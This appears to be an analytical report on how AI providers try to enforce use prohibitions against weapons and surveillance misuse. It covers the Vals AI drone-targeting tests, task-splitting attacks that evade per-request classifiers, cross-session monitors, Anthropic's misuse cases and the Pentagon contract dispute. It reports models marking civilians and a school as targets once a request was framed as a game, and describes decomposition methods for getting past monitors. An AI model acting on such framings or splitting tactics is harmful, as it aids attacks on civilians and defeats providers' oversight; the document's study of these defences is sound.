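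| Only for treatment | Violation proved | Undecided |
| Not for profit | Compliance proved | Undecided |

Most use prohibitions for AI forbid military or exploitative use and permit everything else. An audit under such a rule can clear a customer but cannot prove a violation, because some permitted purpose may explain the same log. Suppose a contract instead allows a drug-discovery model only for work on antidotes. If the log contains steps that no sensible search for an antidote would include, the provider has evidence of a breach.

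Tschantz and colleagues also use the method to derive a practical rule for doctors with access to a regional database. They consider a doctor who reads the record of a patient with a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming in for treatment. In their simulations, the doctor's purpose could be treatment only if reading the record improved care about 9,700 times as much as studying general medical literature. A hospital could therefore forbid doctors to open the records of patients they have no particular reason to expect.

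Tschantz and colleagues also tested whether people judge purpose by the plan behind an action. They asked participants about a hospital employee who shares a patient's record under a rule that allows sharing only for treatment. Of the 187 participants whose answers they analysed, 95% said the employee obeyed the rule when the plan was to treat the patient but the treatment failed. When the plan was to cut costs and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the employee broke the rule and 24% said the employee obeyed it. The researchers acknowledge that mentioning plans may have prompted participants to think about them. If most people do judge purpose by the plan, even an auditor who sees the result of an action may not know its purpose. A prohibition on effects, such as directing a weapon, avoids this difficulty but requires someone to observe the weapon.

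Inferring a person's purpose from their actions requires a model of everything they could reasonably have done. It also assumes that people plan well, and it is harder when someone has several purposes at once. A hospital can describe a doctor's options in some detail, but the customers of a general-purpose AI model have far more, and almost any single request fits some permitted plan.

### Fourteen models asked to find targets

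Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested how 14 models from eight developers responded to requests that could form part of an autonomous weapons system. It tested them in three settings and reported the results on 17 November 2026 in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*.

In the first setting, target identification, the models had to mark the military targets in images of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The researchers built the battlefield as a three-dimensional scene with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in it to imitate kamikaze, bomber and observer drones, and made the images look like real footage. In the second setting, a battlefield survey, a model reported whether each drone image showed a person. Every positive report led to a simulated strike, and the model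 then saw the casualties. In one version it also chose where the drone went next. The third setting used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. A US strike in February 2026 hit the school and killed over 150 civilians, most of them children.

Every model marked targets at least some of the time. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each marked at least one target in 71% of the drone trials. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models complied immediately, and almost all did once the researchers described the task as a game. No classifier blocked a request in any setting,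 so the only resistance came from the models' refusals.

Most models continued the battlefield survey after seeing casualties. In one run GPT-6 Astra surveyed all 30 locations, although 20 of its reports led to an image of the aftermath. *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов. Достаточно назвать войну игрой* (Antipov, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 recognised what was happening and stopped, but only after eight reports had led to strikes. The victims included children, a surrendering soldier and people in press or aid-agency vests.

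The researchers used satellite images from 2024 and 2025, before the strike. By then a fence had separated the school from the complex for several years, and the more detailed images showed children in a playground. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials (69%), and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 6%. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that three OpenAI models marked the school only when the researchers presented the task as a game.

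| Result | Model | Task as first given | Task presented as a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked at least one target in a drone image | GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Marked at least one target in a drone image | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| Stopped during the survey (one scenario) | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 90% | about 20% |
| Marked the Minab school | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| Marked the Minab school | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
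| Marked the Minab school | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| Marked the Minab school | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

The drone figures count any marked target, including soldiers and tanks, so they measure the models' willingness to help, not how often they make mistakes about civilians. Vals AI did not test how accurately the models find targets, whether their answers comply with the law of armed conflict, or how they perform in real US military workflows. It also did not ask the models to decide on strikes, which they typically refuse to do. It considers general-purpose models impractical for live targeting at present because they are too slow and too large for onboard computers. It sees a more immediate danger in someone using them to label large amounts of battlefield footage and then training a dedicated targeting system on the labeled footage.

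Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that a proper test of military AI has to cover the whole targeting system, including the data, the operators, the command structure and how quickly people must decide. By that standard, Vals AI tested only one component, but its study is still good evidence about refusals because a provider relies on that component to enforce its rules.

The results for games fit the indistinguishability argument. Game developers have ordinary reasons to ask a model about simulated battles, so when a user presents a task as a game, the model must either accept that description or turn away real developers too. Many models accepted it. They used the stated purpose as a proxy for the actual one, and any user could easily change the stated purpose.

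In other cases, as with Grok, the models had evidence of the purpose and many helped anyway. The drone task asked for military targets outright, and the survey showed the models the consequences of their reports. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same satellite images, so the difference between 6% and 69% must come from the models. Marking the school was also a mistake whatever the user's purpose, because a law-abiding military would not want a school on its target list.

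EdgeRunner AI's military benchmark counted refusals as failures, since soldiers might need the answers. Vals AI regards compliance as the problem, since insurgents or criminals could make the same requests. Both can be right about the same request, and a model changed to satisfy one will do worse by the other's standard unless it knows who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI are making changes in line with Vals AI's view. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told TechCrunch the requests in the study broke its rules and promised more safeguards, while OpenAI said it was updating its models' training to deal with drones and the software that runs them.

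### What history, identity and connected tools add

However, a provider can see more than one request. It may know who the customer is, what the account asked last week and which software receives the answers. Adding this information can split a group of identical records into smaller groups with different shares of forbidden uses. It never raises the minimum error, because a monitor can ignore information that does not help.

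Suppose 1,000 users send the same request, 50 of them for a forbidden purpose, and allowing a forbidden use does ten times as much harm as blocking a permitted one. The provider's best choice is to allow all the requests, which does as much harm as blocking 500 permitted uses. The provider then looks at the users' histories and finds that 100 users have an unusual pattern of earlier requests, and that 30 of those users have a forbidden purpose.

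| Group | Users | Forbidden purpose | Cost if allowed | Cost if blocked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without histories | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 950 | Allow |
| Ordinary history | 900 | 20 | 200 | 880 | Allow |
| Unusual history | 100 | 30 | 300 | 70 | Block |

Using the histories, the provider misses 20 misusers and blocks 70 legitimate users. The number of errors rises from 50 to 90, but the total cost falls from 500 to 270 because blocking a legitimate user costs a tenth as much as missing a misuser.

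If both kinds of error were equally harmful, the histories would not help, because misusers are a minority in each group and so the provider would do best to allow everyone.

The gain also depends on misusers not adapting. Suppose 25 of the 30 misusers with unusual histories learn to make their histories look ordinary. Only 5 of the 75 users who still have unusual histories then have a forbidden purpose. Allowing those 75 users causes a loss of 50, while blocking them causes a loss of 70, so the provider allows everyone again and the total loss returns to 500.

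A user's history is most useful when their purpose takes many steps to carry out. An analyst may find a sequence of requests that only a forbidden plan explains. Anthropic says a report from its Threat Intelligence Team includes instances of misuse in surveillance and conventional weapons. These cases show that providers can recognise some forbidden purposes, but not how many they miss. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) notes that identical wording alone cannot reveal hidden intent, and leaves open how much a user's history would help.

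An older proposal for databases compares each request with earlier requests made for the same declared purpose and flags those that differ. Tschantz and colleagues think this may be practical, but point out that it can miss violations and flag innocent requests. It also requires the provider to keep everyone's history, including what people ask AI models about their illnesses, debts and marriages. In the invented example, the provider examines the histories of 950 legitimate users to find 50 misusers.

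Checking a user's identity helps most when a rule depends on who is asking. If only licensed laboratories may use a model, checking the licence settles most cases. Identity helps much less when the same person could have a permitted or a prohibited purpose. Tschantz and colleagues make this point about systems that grant access by job, where a doctor who is allowed to open a record can still misuse it. Some hospitals let doctors open any record so that emergency care isn't delayed, and look for abuse afterwards. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the company knew exactly who its customer was but disagreed with it about what it could do.

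Identity checks also end anonymous use for everyone. A journalist investigating a weapons programme, or someone seeking advice about a violent partner, may have good reason not to attach their name to a question. If the checks deter them, the provider's error rate will not include them, because they never send a request.

Connected tools can reveal more about a use than the wording of a request. A model that sends commands to a flight controller is probably flying something, so the provider can rule out uses such as essay writing. But the same controller may fly a survey drone or an armed one. Customers can also put their own software between the model and the machine, which hides the controller from the provider. To learn more, the provider would have to inspect the customer's systems, which could expose trade secrets, military plans or footage of people who never consented.

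Two uses with different purposes can leave the provider with identical records. A military unit may use the same account, drone and software to look for survivors on Monday and for targets on Tuesday. The difference lies in the unit's orders, which the provider does not see.

A provider can make its request log more useful by asking customers to declare a purpose in advance and allowing only that purpose. The declaration may be false, but it gives an auditor a specific plan to compare with the log. A company that declares crop surveys and then repeatedly asks where the people are has more to explain than one that declared nothing. The comparison works only if the log records enough of the customer's work, and a customer can prevent that by splitting the work across several accounts or providers so that each log shows only a harmless part.

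## Forbidden uses assembled from permitted parts

A security service that wants to follow journalists around a city needs software that reads number plates, plots vehicles on a map, and matches two lists of people. Car parks already need software to read plates, delivery firms to map vehicles, and shops to match customer lists. The security service can ask an AI model to write each program separately, and a provider that bans surveillance would have no obvious reason to refuse any of the requests.

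This is composition, in which the rules allow each step but forbid the combination, and no single check covers all the steps. The problem differs from that of the stalker and the rescue team, whose requests are identical from start to finish. The security service's complete record could be quite revealing, because running a car park doesn't require a list of journalists, but the provider checks the record one piece at a time. Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file shows that a monitor can enforce a ban on a combination of permitted steps if it tracks the earlier ones.

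How easily a provider can connect the parts depends on where the user sends them. A user with one account can open a new session for each part. Many monitors check each session separately, but the provider has all the sessions and could read them together. If the user spreads the parts over several accounts, the provider must first work out which accounts belong together. The user can also send the parts to different companies' models. Each company then has a record of only the parts it received, and no company has a record of parts sent to a model running on the user's own computer.

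### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose a classifier flags a forbidden request 90% of the time when the user sends it whole. The user divides the work into ten parts, and the classifier flags each part 2% of the time. If the flags are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

The user would have to send 114 parts for the chance to reach 90% again. A flag on one part is also weak evidence. If the classifier flags 1% of ordinary requests, a legitimate customer who sends ten of them has nearly a 10% chance of being flagged, so a provider that banned every flagged account would ban many legitimate customers.

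Suppose the provider adds a second monitor that reads linked requests together, and the two monitors catch the plan 80% of the time when they have all ten parts.

| How the user sends the work | Caught by checking each request | Caught by also reading linked requests |
|---|---|---|
| One whole request | 90% | 90% |
| Ten parts from one account | 18% | 80% |
| Ten parts from several accounts, which the provider manages to link half the time | 18% | 49% |
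| Ten parts to several providers, none with enough parts to recognise the plan | 18% | 18% |

When all the requests come from one account, reading them in sequence recovers 62 of the 72 percentage points that the provider lost to splitting, but it recovers none when the requests are spread across several providers.

### What a filter on meaning cannot decide

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined the theoretical limits of filters. They define a filter as something that compares each text with a set of permitted texts and replaces anything outside the set, for example with a refusal. The rule that defines the set may concern form, such as a list of banned words, or meaning, such as whether a text explains how to break the law. Most use prohibitions need a rule about meaning.

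Some forbidden texts are programs. A provider may want to block any program that would behave as malware, but Rice's theorem (1953) states that no general method can decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones. They cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

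They then prove that, for texts of limited length, the only consistent rules about meaning are to allow everything or to allow nothing if the model can put its answers into a user's private code. Such a code turns a forbidden text into an innocent-looking one that means the same thing to that user, so a rule about meaning has to forbid the coded text as well. But the filter doesn't have the user's code, and for any permitted text there is some code that turns a forbidden text into it. A filter that forbids any text therefore has to forbid them all.

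This result is a worst case. It requires a model that can apply any code accurately, and it covers only filters that examine the answer alone. A filter that also reads the request might find the instructions for the code there, and Glukhov and colleagues say the strict result does not extend to such filters. Their analysis also leaves out monitors that examine a model's internal computations.

Their argument about composition is harder to get around because it also applies to filters on requests. The meaning of a complex text depends on its parts and how they are joined, so a filter can ensure that each answer is permitted, but not that everything a user could build from those answers is. Their example is ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its separate functions, such as encrypting a file, have ordinary uses. A provider could rule out forbidden uses by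 approving a fixed list of requests and answers in advance and checking every combination, but the model would then be little more than a large lookup table.

The user still has to know how the parts fit together, although the model may explain that too. All forbidden texts consist of permitted letters, but someone who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text. Composition therefore helps most when the parts are difficult and the assembly is easy. A rocket engineer who lacks programmers can gain a great deal from it, much more than a novice who does not know what to ask for.

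If no single answer can be judged alone, a provider might instead measure what a user learns from a whole series. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose such a measure. Let p₀ be the user's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the series, and p₁ the confidence afterwards:

Leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ ÷ p₀)

With natural logarithms, a rise in the user's confidence in an answer from 10% to 90% counts as leakage of 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but in the second case the user still doesn't know the answer. A provider could cap the expected leakage by withholding some answers at random. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any such cap makes the model less useful to honest users, who often need the same information. The guarantee also covers only a limited number of questions, so a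 user could get a new allowance by opening a second account.

### Combining a capable model with a compliant one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an early experiment in splitting a malicious task between models. The experiment paired strong models that refuse malicious requests with weaker ones that comply but often lack the skill. The strong model did the difficult, harmless part and the weak model did the easy, malicious part. One task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, while neither exceeded about 3% alone.

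Another model, GPT-4, graded the code, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that human security experts would have been better judges. Some grading errors would not remove a gap this large. The strong model did only harmless work, so a safety test of that model alone would have found nothing wrong.

Later studies confirm that splitting a task across requests gets it past checks on single requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found this for difficult biology questions that the strongest models mostly refused when asked directly. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models the same harmful tasks in a single request and in separate sessions. Splitting doubled the average success rate from 18.7% to 37.4%, although it made no meaningful difference for some models. They counted a run as a success if it produced at least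 half of the components on their list, so many successes were incomplete.

### Campaigns that Anthropic caught

Attackers have also used composition outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group's software divided each intrusion into tasks such as scanning a network or testing login details, passed them to copies of Claude and combined the results. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

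The false story worked for a while, but the sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September 2025. Anthropic does not say how long the campaign had been running by then. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. At its peak the group sent several requests per second, a pattern that is visible even if each request is innocent on its own, so a slower campaign would have been less conspicuous.

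Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It was published on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Six of its cases concern conventional weapons, a category absent from the company's earlier reports, and several others concern surveillance.

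| Case | What the actors asked for | What exposed them | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided weapons, Yemen | Guidance and control software | Internal investigation | Banned after a rocket test; no dates given |
| Drone swarm, Russia | Coordination and targeting software | Internal investigation | Began in mid-May 2026; banned by the end of August |
| Electronic warfare, China | Software that models air defences and ranks targets | Internal investigation | Banned after 12 versions; no dates given |
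| Phone interception, Mali | Components of a national surveillance platform | Not stated | Banned by July 2026; platform unaffected |
| Social media profiling, Persian Gulf | Sorting of users by location and politics | Not stated | Banned in June 2026, at the pilot stage |

The Yemeni cell is the clearest example of composition. It concealed what the software was for and divided the work among sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. It ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write code, one to do research and one to review. Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. By the time of the ban, it had also built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

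Evidence of a project's purpose can appear late. The Chinese developer of the electronic-warfare software changed the software's default scenario partway through to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and air bases. An analyst who read only the earlier sessions would have missed this. In the Russian case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, but eight contained only ordinary freelance work, so pooling the accounts would have mixed the weapons project with unrelated jobs.

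Two Iranian cases show that splitting up a task can weaken an AI model's safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a developer of spying tools, but refused less consistently when the developer broke the work into smaller sessions. Claude also refused when two other units, which Anthropic links to Iranian security bodies, explicitly asked for profiles or propaganda, but it fulfilled many of their requests for surveillance software.

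Combining permitted parts does not explain every failure, because in some cases the conversation itself contained strong evidence of a forbidden use. The consultant who built the Malian platform, which monitors about 25 million SIM cards, had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes reports on individual phone numbers. A Chinese police academy student was refused, asked again and received a list of ten citizens to target for "control".

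Anthropic is the only original source for all these cases, which include only operations it caught. It usually credits an internal investigation without saying whether an automated monitor or a human analyst noticed the activity first. It may have good reasons for leaving this out, since the details would help other groups avoid detection. It also gives little information about timing. The drone project lasted at most three and a half months before the ban, long enough for its developers to load code onto real hardware.

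### Monitors that read a user's sessions together

A provider can respond by assessing what a user has accumulated across sessions. Isak and Dressman built a detector called Magnet that does this. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. A language model then reads the answers from each session and records which of those components they supplied. Magnet combines these records and flags a user who has collected a large enough share of the components for any attack. It does not use the user's stated purpose, and harmless sessions do not change the share.

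In tests, a detector that judged sessions separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0%. When either detector flagged a user, it was right at least 95% of the time, but that figure depends on how common attackers are. Isak and Dressman describe their test set as balanced. If that means half attackers and half harmless users, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. If one in a thousand real customers were an attacker, Magnet would, at the same rates, flag nearly 50 innocent people for each attacker it caught, so a provider would need a human review before banning anyone. Magnet can also find only the combinations on its list, so it misses attacks that experts have not foreseen.

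*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether a language model could do without the list if it had everything the user had ever sent. When the attacks became visible only across sessions, the model with the full log lost about half of its detection rate, and so did a model that judged each session alone. The full log was well within the amount of text the model could process, so the model had the relevant evidence but missed it. A version that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments lost less of its detection rate. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and one family of models.

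Brown and colleagues also had their monitor keep each user's most suspicious requests. This raised one model's score from 71% to 86%, where the score is how often the monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, and 50% is chance. False alarms still rose considerably when harmful users mixed in many harmless requests.

Even within a single session, harm is harder to detect when the session is long. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compared classifiers with monitors that read a model's internal computations. Most detected harm less well as sessions grew longer, and they also had more chances to raise false alarms. One design still performed well in long sessions, so the decline is not inevitable.

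### Linking separate accounts

When the parts come from different accounts, the provider first has to find them among everyone else's requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for this. It scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the requests together and decides whether they form one operation.

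In an initial test, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation but only 20% of those spread across accounts. The main test mixed attacks into streams with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
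|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. During two months of attempts to defeat it, Brown and colleagues found that it caught people who tried variations of the same trick from several accounts. They say it "does not solve" the problem, since an attacker who disguises the parts thoroughly can leave them with too little in common for the monitor to detect the attack.

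Its false alarms would be a serious problem at scale. In the larger stream, a refusal rate of 1.47% means 147 harmless conversations refused for every 100 harmful ones present, and a real provider would probably have a far higher proportion of harmless conversations. The refusals may also affect some users more than others. The study's attacks were security exercises of the kind students solve for practice, which the researchers treated as forbidden for the test. A class working on the same assignment would produce the kind of cluster that the monitor is designed to detect.

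### When no provider has all the parts

Each of these monitors works within a single company. Isak and Dressman did not test attackers who send each part to whichever model is least likely to refuse it, but they expect this to succeed more often than the attacks they studied. A monitor that covered several providers would need access to all their customers' conversations, which would expose personal and commercial secrets to another organisation. Competing companies would also have to agree to it.

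Providers can warn each other about misuse without sharing all their information. Anthropic found a network producing political posts in Kenya after OpenAI told it about similar activity on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic also gives other companies details of the accounts and methods it uncovers. This sharing helps once one provider has recognised an operation, but if each provider has only harmless-looking parts, none of them has a reason to send the first warning.

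A provider may never see some of the parts. The developer of the electronic-warfare software ran a separate model on an internal network alongside Claude. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some actors had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's enforcement made Claude too inconvenient. The Malian platform was designed from the start to run on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further development with Claude but did not stop the surveillance.

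## Keeping the model in the cloud: the case of autonomous weapons

A provider can cut off a customer's access to a model that runs in a data centre, but not to a local copy held by the customer. OpenAI claimed a further benefit when it agreed to supply the US military, arguing that its models could not power a fully autonomous weapon because they would run only in the cloud.

### Three suppliers and their contracts

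In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the government released after a lawsuit.

Anthropic was already supplying national security agencies with models called Claude Gov. Its usage policy for them allowed analyzing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order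 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the two bans in emails to the Pentagon by saying that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address.

The Pentagon's main reason was that the military should decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also gave a practical reason. By his account, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. In a memo of 2 March 2026, he warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation.

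On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks the same day, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The agreement allows use for "all lawful purposes" but adds limits on weapons and surveillance. OpenAI also sends security-cleared engineers to work with the government.

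Google's classified deal came later. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they allow "lawful operational use". So the public does not know whether Google's contract contains any limits on autonomous weapons.

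| Supplier | Limits on use | Who controls the monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | The customer |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with some limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | OpenAI |
| Google | "Lawful operational use"; other terms not public | Not public |

The district court struck down one of Anthropic's two designations, finding that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating further use of Claude as a security risk. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed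 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has meanwhile been replacing Claude. In September, Michael said that about 90% of its classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often.

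### The cloud-only argument

OpenAI's argument has three premises:

1. A fully autonomous weapon must be able to decide without a data link.
2. It must therefore carry the model that it uses to decide.
3. OpenAI does not supply its models for use on devices.

If all three are true, an OpenAI model cannot power such a weapon. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains the reasoning behind the first two. A battlefield weapon has to make decisions in real time, and an enemy could easily cut its connection to a data centre.

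The first premise depends on whether "autonomous" means that the weapon works without a connection or that it strikes without a person deciding that it should. A weapon can be autonomous in one sense and not the other. Anthropic's objection concerns the second sense, because it is that current AI is too unreliable to be trusted with the decision to strike.

| | Model in the cloud | Model on the drone |
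|---|---|---|
| A person decides to strike | The model proposes a target and an officer approves it | An officer chooses a target and the drone completes the attack |
| No person decides to strike | The drone sends pictures and attacks whatever the model chooses | The drone finds and attacks targets alone |

Keeping the model off the drone prevents both cases in the last column, even the one in which an officer chooses the target. A connected drone can still attack whatever a cloud model selects.

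OpenAI could reply that a weapon is fully autonomous only if it can work without a connection. That would make the first premise true by definition, but the argument would no longer cover connected weapons. OpenAI's stated red line does cover them, because it rules out using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons, with no exception for weapons that have a data link. Transformer cites a 2019 report in which the International Committee of the Red Cross found no general agreement on what "autonomous" means or how it differs from "automated".

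Anthropic also rejected the sharp distinction between cloud and edge, according to an article in The Atlantic, quoted by Transformer, that calls it "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can now belong to mesh networks, in which each machine passes data to others, and these networks can include cloud data centres. The drones can operate alone if they have to, but the military will want to keep them connected because the most powerful models are in the cloud.

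### Dividing the work between cloud and drone

The second premise holds only if one model makes all the decisions, but a weapon can carry a small model for the last part of an attack and rely on a large one for the rest.

Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second and a cloud model takes 4 seconds to answer a question. The drone covers 100 metres between answers, so the cloud model cannot steer it into a moving car. But if the drone starts 5 kilometres away, it flies for 200 seconds, enough time for 50 answers about which vehicle to attack. The drone then needs only a small model on board to follow the chosen vehicle, and OpenAI's model can stay in the cloud.

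Some drones in Ukraine already divide the work like this, with a person choosing the target. One of them, the Bumblebee, then completes the attack independently, according to Transformer. Transformer also reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often make split-second judgements on a cheap onboard computer and do the rest of their processing in the cloud. If a cloud model chose the target instead of a person, the equipment on the drone could stay much the same.

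Sometimes the large model can finish its work before the drone takes off. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, published on 10 September 2026, includes tests of how well models can find people. In one, Claude Mythos Preview had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person and who was worth investigating. It took about 11 minutes to go through roughly 37,000 words of posts, which a human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. In another test, it located 23.7% of 6,000 outdoor and other everyday photographs to within a kilometre, using only what was visible in the picture.

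The posts in the first test were artificial, and a location accurate to a kilometre is too imprecise for aiming a weapon. But such answers can narrow a search, and an officer could take them to the drone's operators on paper, without any data link to the weapon. A source familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations told The Verge, as quoted in Transformer, that most of the decisions leading up to a strike involve powerful algorithms in the cloud, even when a local machine makes the final one.

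OpenAI's models are already available in a system of this kind. Palantir's Maven helps the US military analyse intelligence and find targets. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better than Claude. This shows that a model can be part of a military targeting system without leaving the cloud, though Michael did not say what they used ChatGPT for, so it is unclear whether it selects targets.

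### Guidance software written in the cloud

The third premise is true if OpenAI keeps its promise, but it covers only the model's weights. A model in a data centre can write a program that steers a drone, and an engineer can copy that program onto the drone, where it runs without the model or a data link. Groups in Yemen and Russia have already used Claude for weapons software, according to misuse cases Anthropic published in September.

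Anthropic tested how well models write such programs. Each simulated launch began with a small drone in the air, 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle. The drone had a camera and motion and pressure sensors, but no satellite navigation. The simulation marked the vehicle in the first camera image, and the program then had to track it and fly the drone into it within 90 seconds. After each launch, the model received the result and the flight records and could revise its program.

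The nine settings differed in the vehicle's movement, colours and surroundings. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each setting, or 540 launches in total. Four of the models were Anthropic's, and the fifth was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Hits on a parked, high-visibility car | Hits on a car at road speed | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
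| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The overall figures are low because of the harder settings. When the car's colour blended into the background, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8% of launches. No model could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. Nearly all of Kimi K3's hits came in the easiest setting.

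The figures count every launch, including those a model used to find its mistakes. A program that missed four times and then hit eight times in a row would score 67%. The percentages therefore measure both how quickly a model reaches a working program and how good that program is.

Kimi K3 did better in a second test, in which the drone had to drop weights on a target. It dropped them within five metres of a stationary target on 83% of flights. With a moving target it did so on 53% of flights, compared with 76% for Opus 5. In a third test, the drone had to reach a destination while an enemy interfered with its satellite navigation. Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres away whenever there was interference. Opus 5 came within five metres on about a third of flights when the signal disappeared, but every model did poorly when a false signal gradually led the drone off course.

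These results come from simulations, and Anthropic acknowledges that nothing replaces testing on real hardware. The simulated camera images were simpler than real ones, which made some things easier and others harder. The test began with the target already identified, so it did not measure whether a model could choose one correctly. It also did not compare engineers working with and without a model's help, so it cannot show how much the models would add to what a weapons developer can already do.

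Anthropic considers the results a minimum, because the models had no internet access and no human partner. That is plausible for a skilled team, but the simulation also left out faulty parts and bad weather other than wind. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells closed models and uses the tests to argue for more research on the safety of open-weight models and for protecting democracies' lead in computing power.

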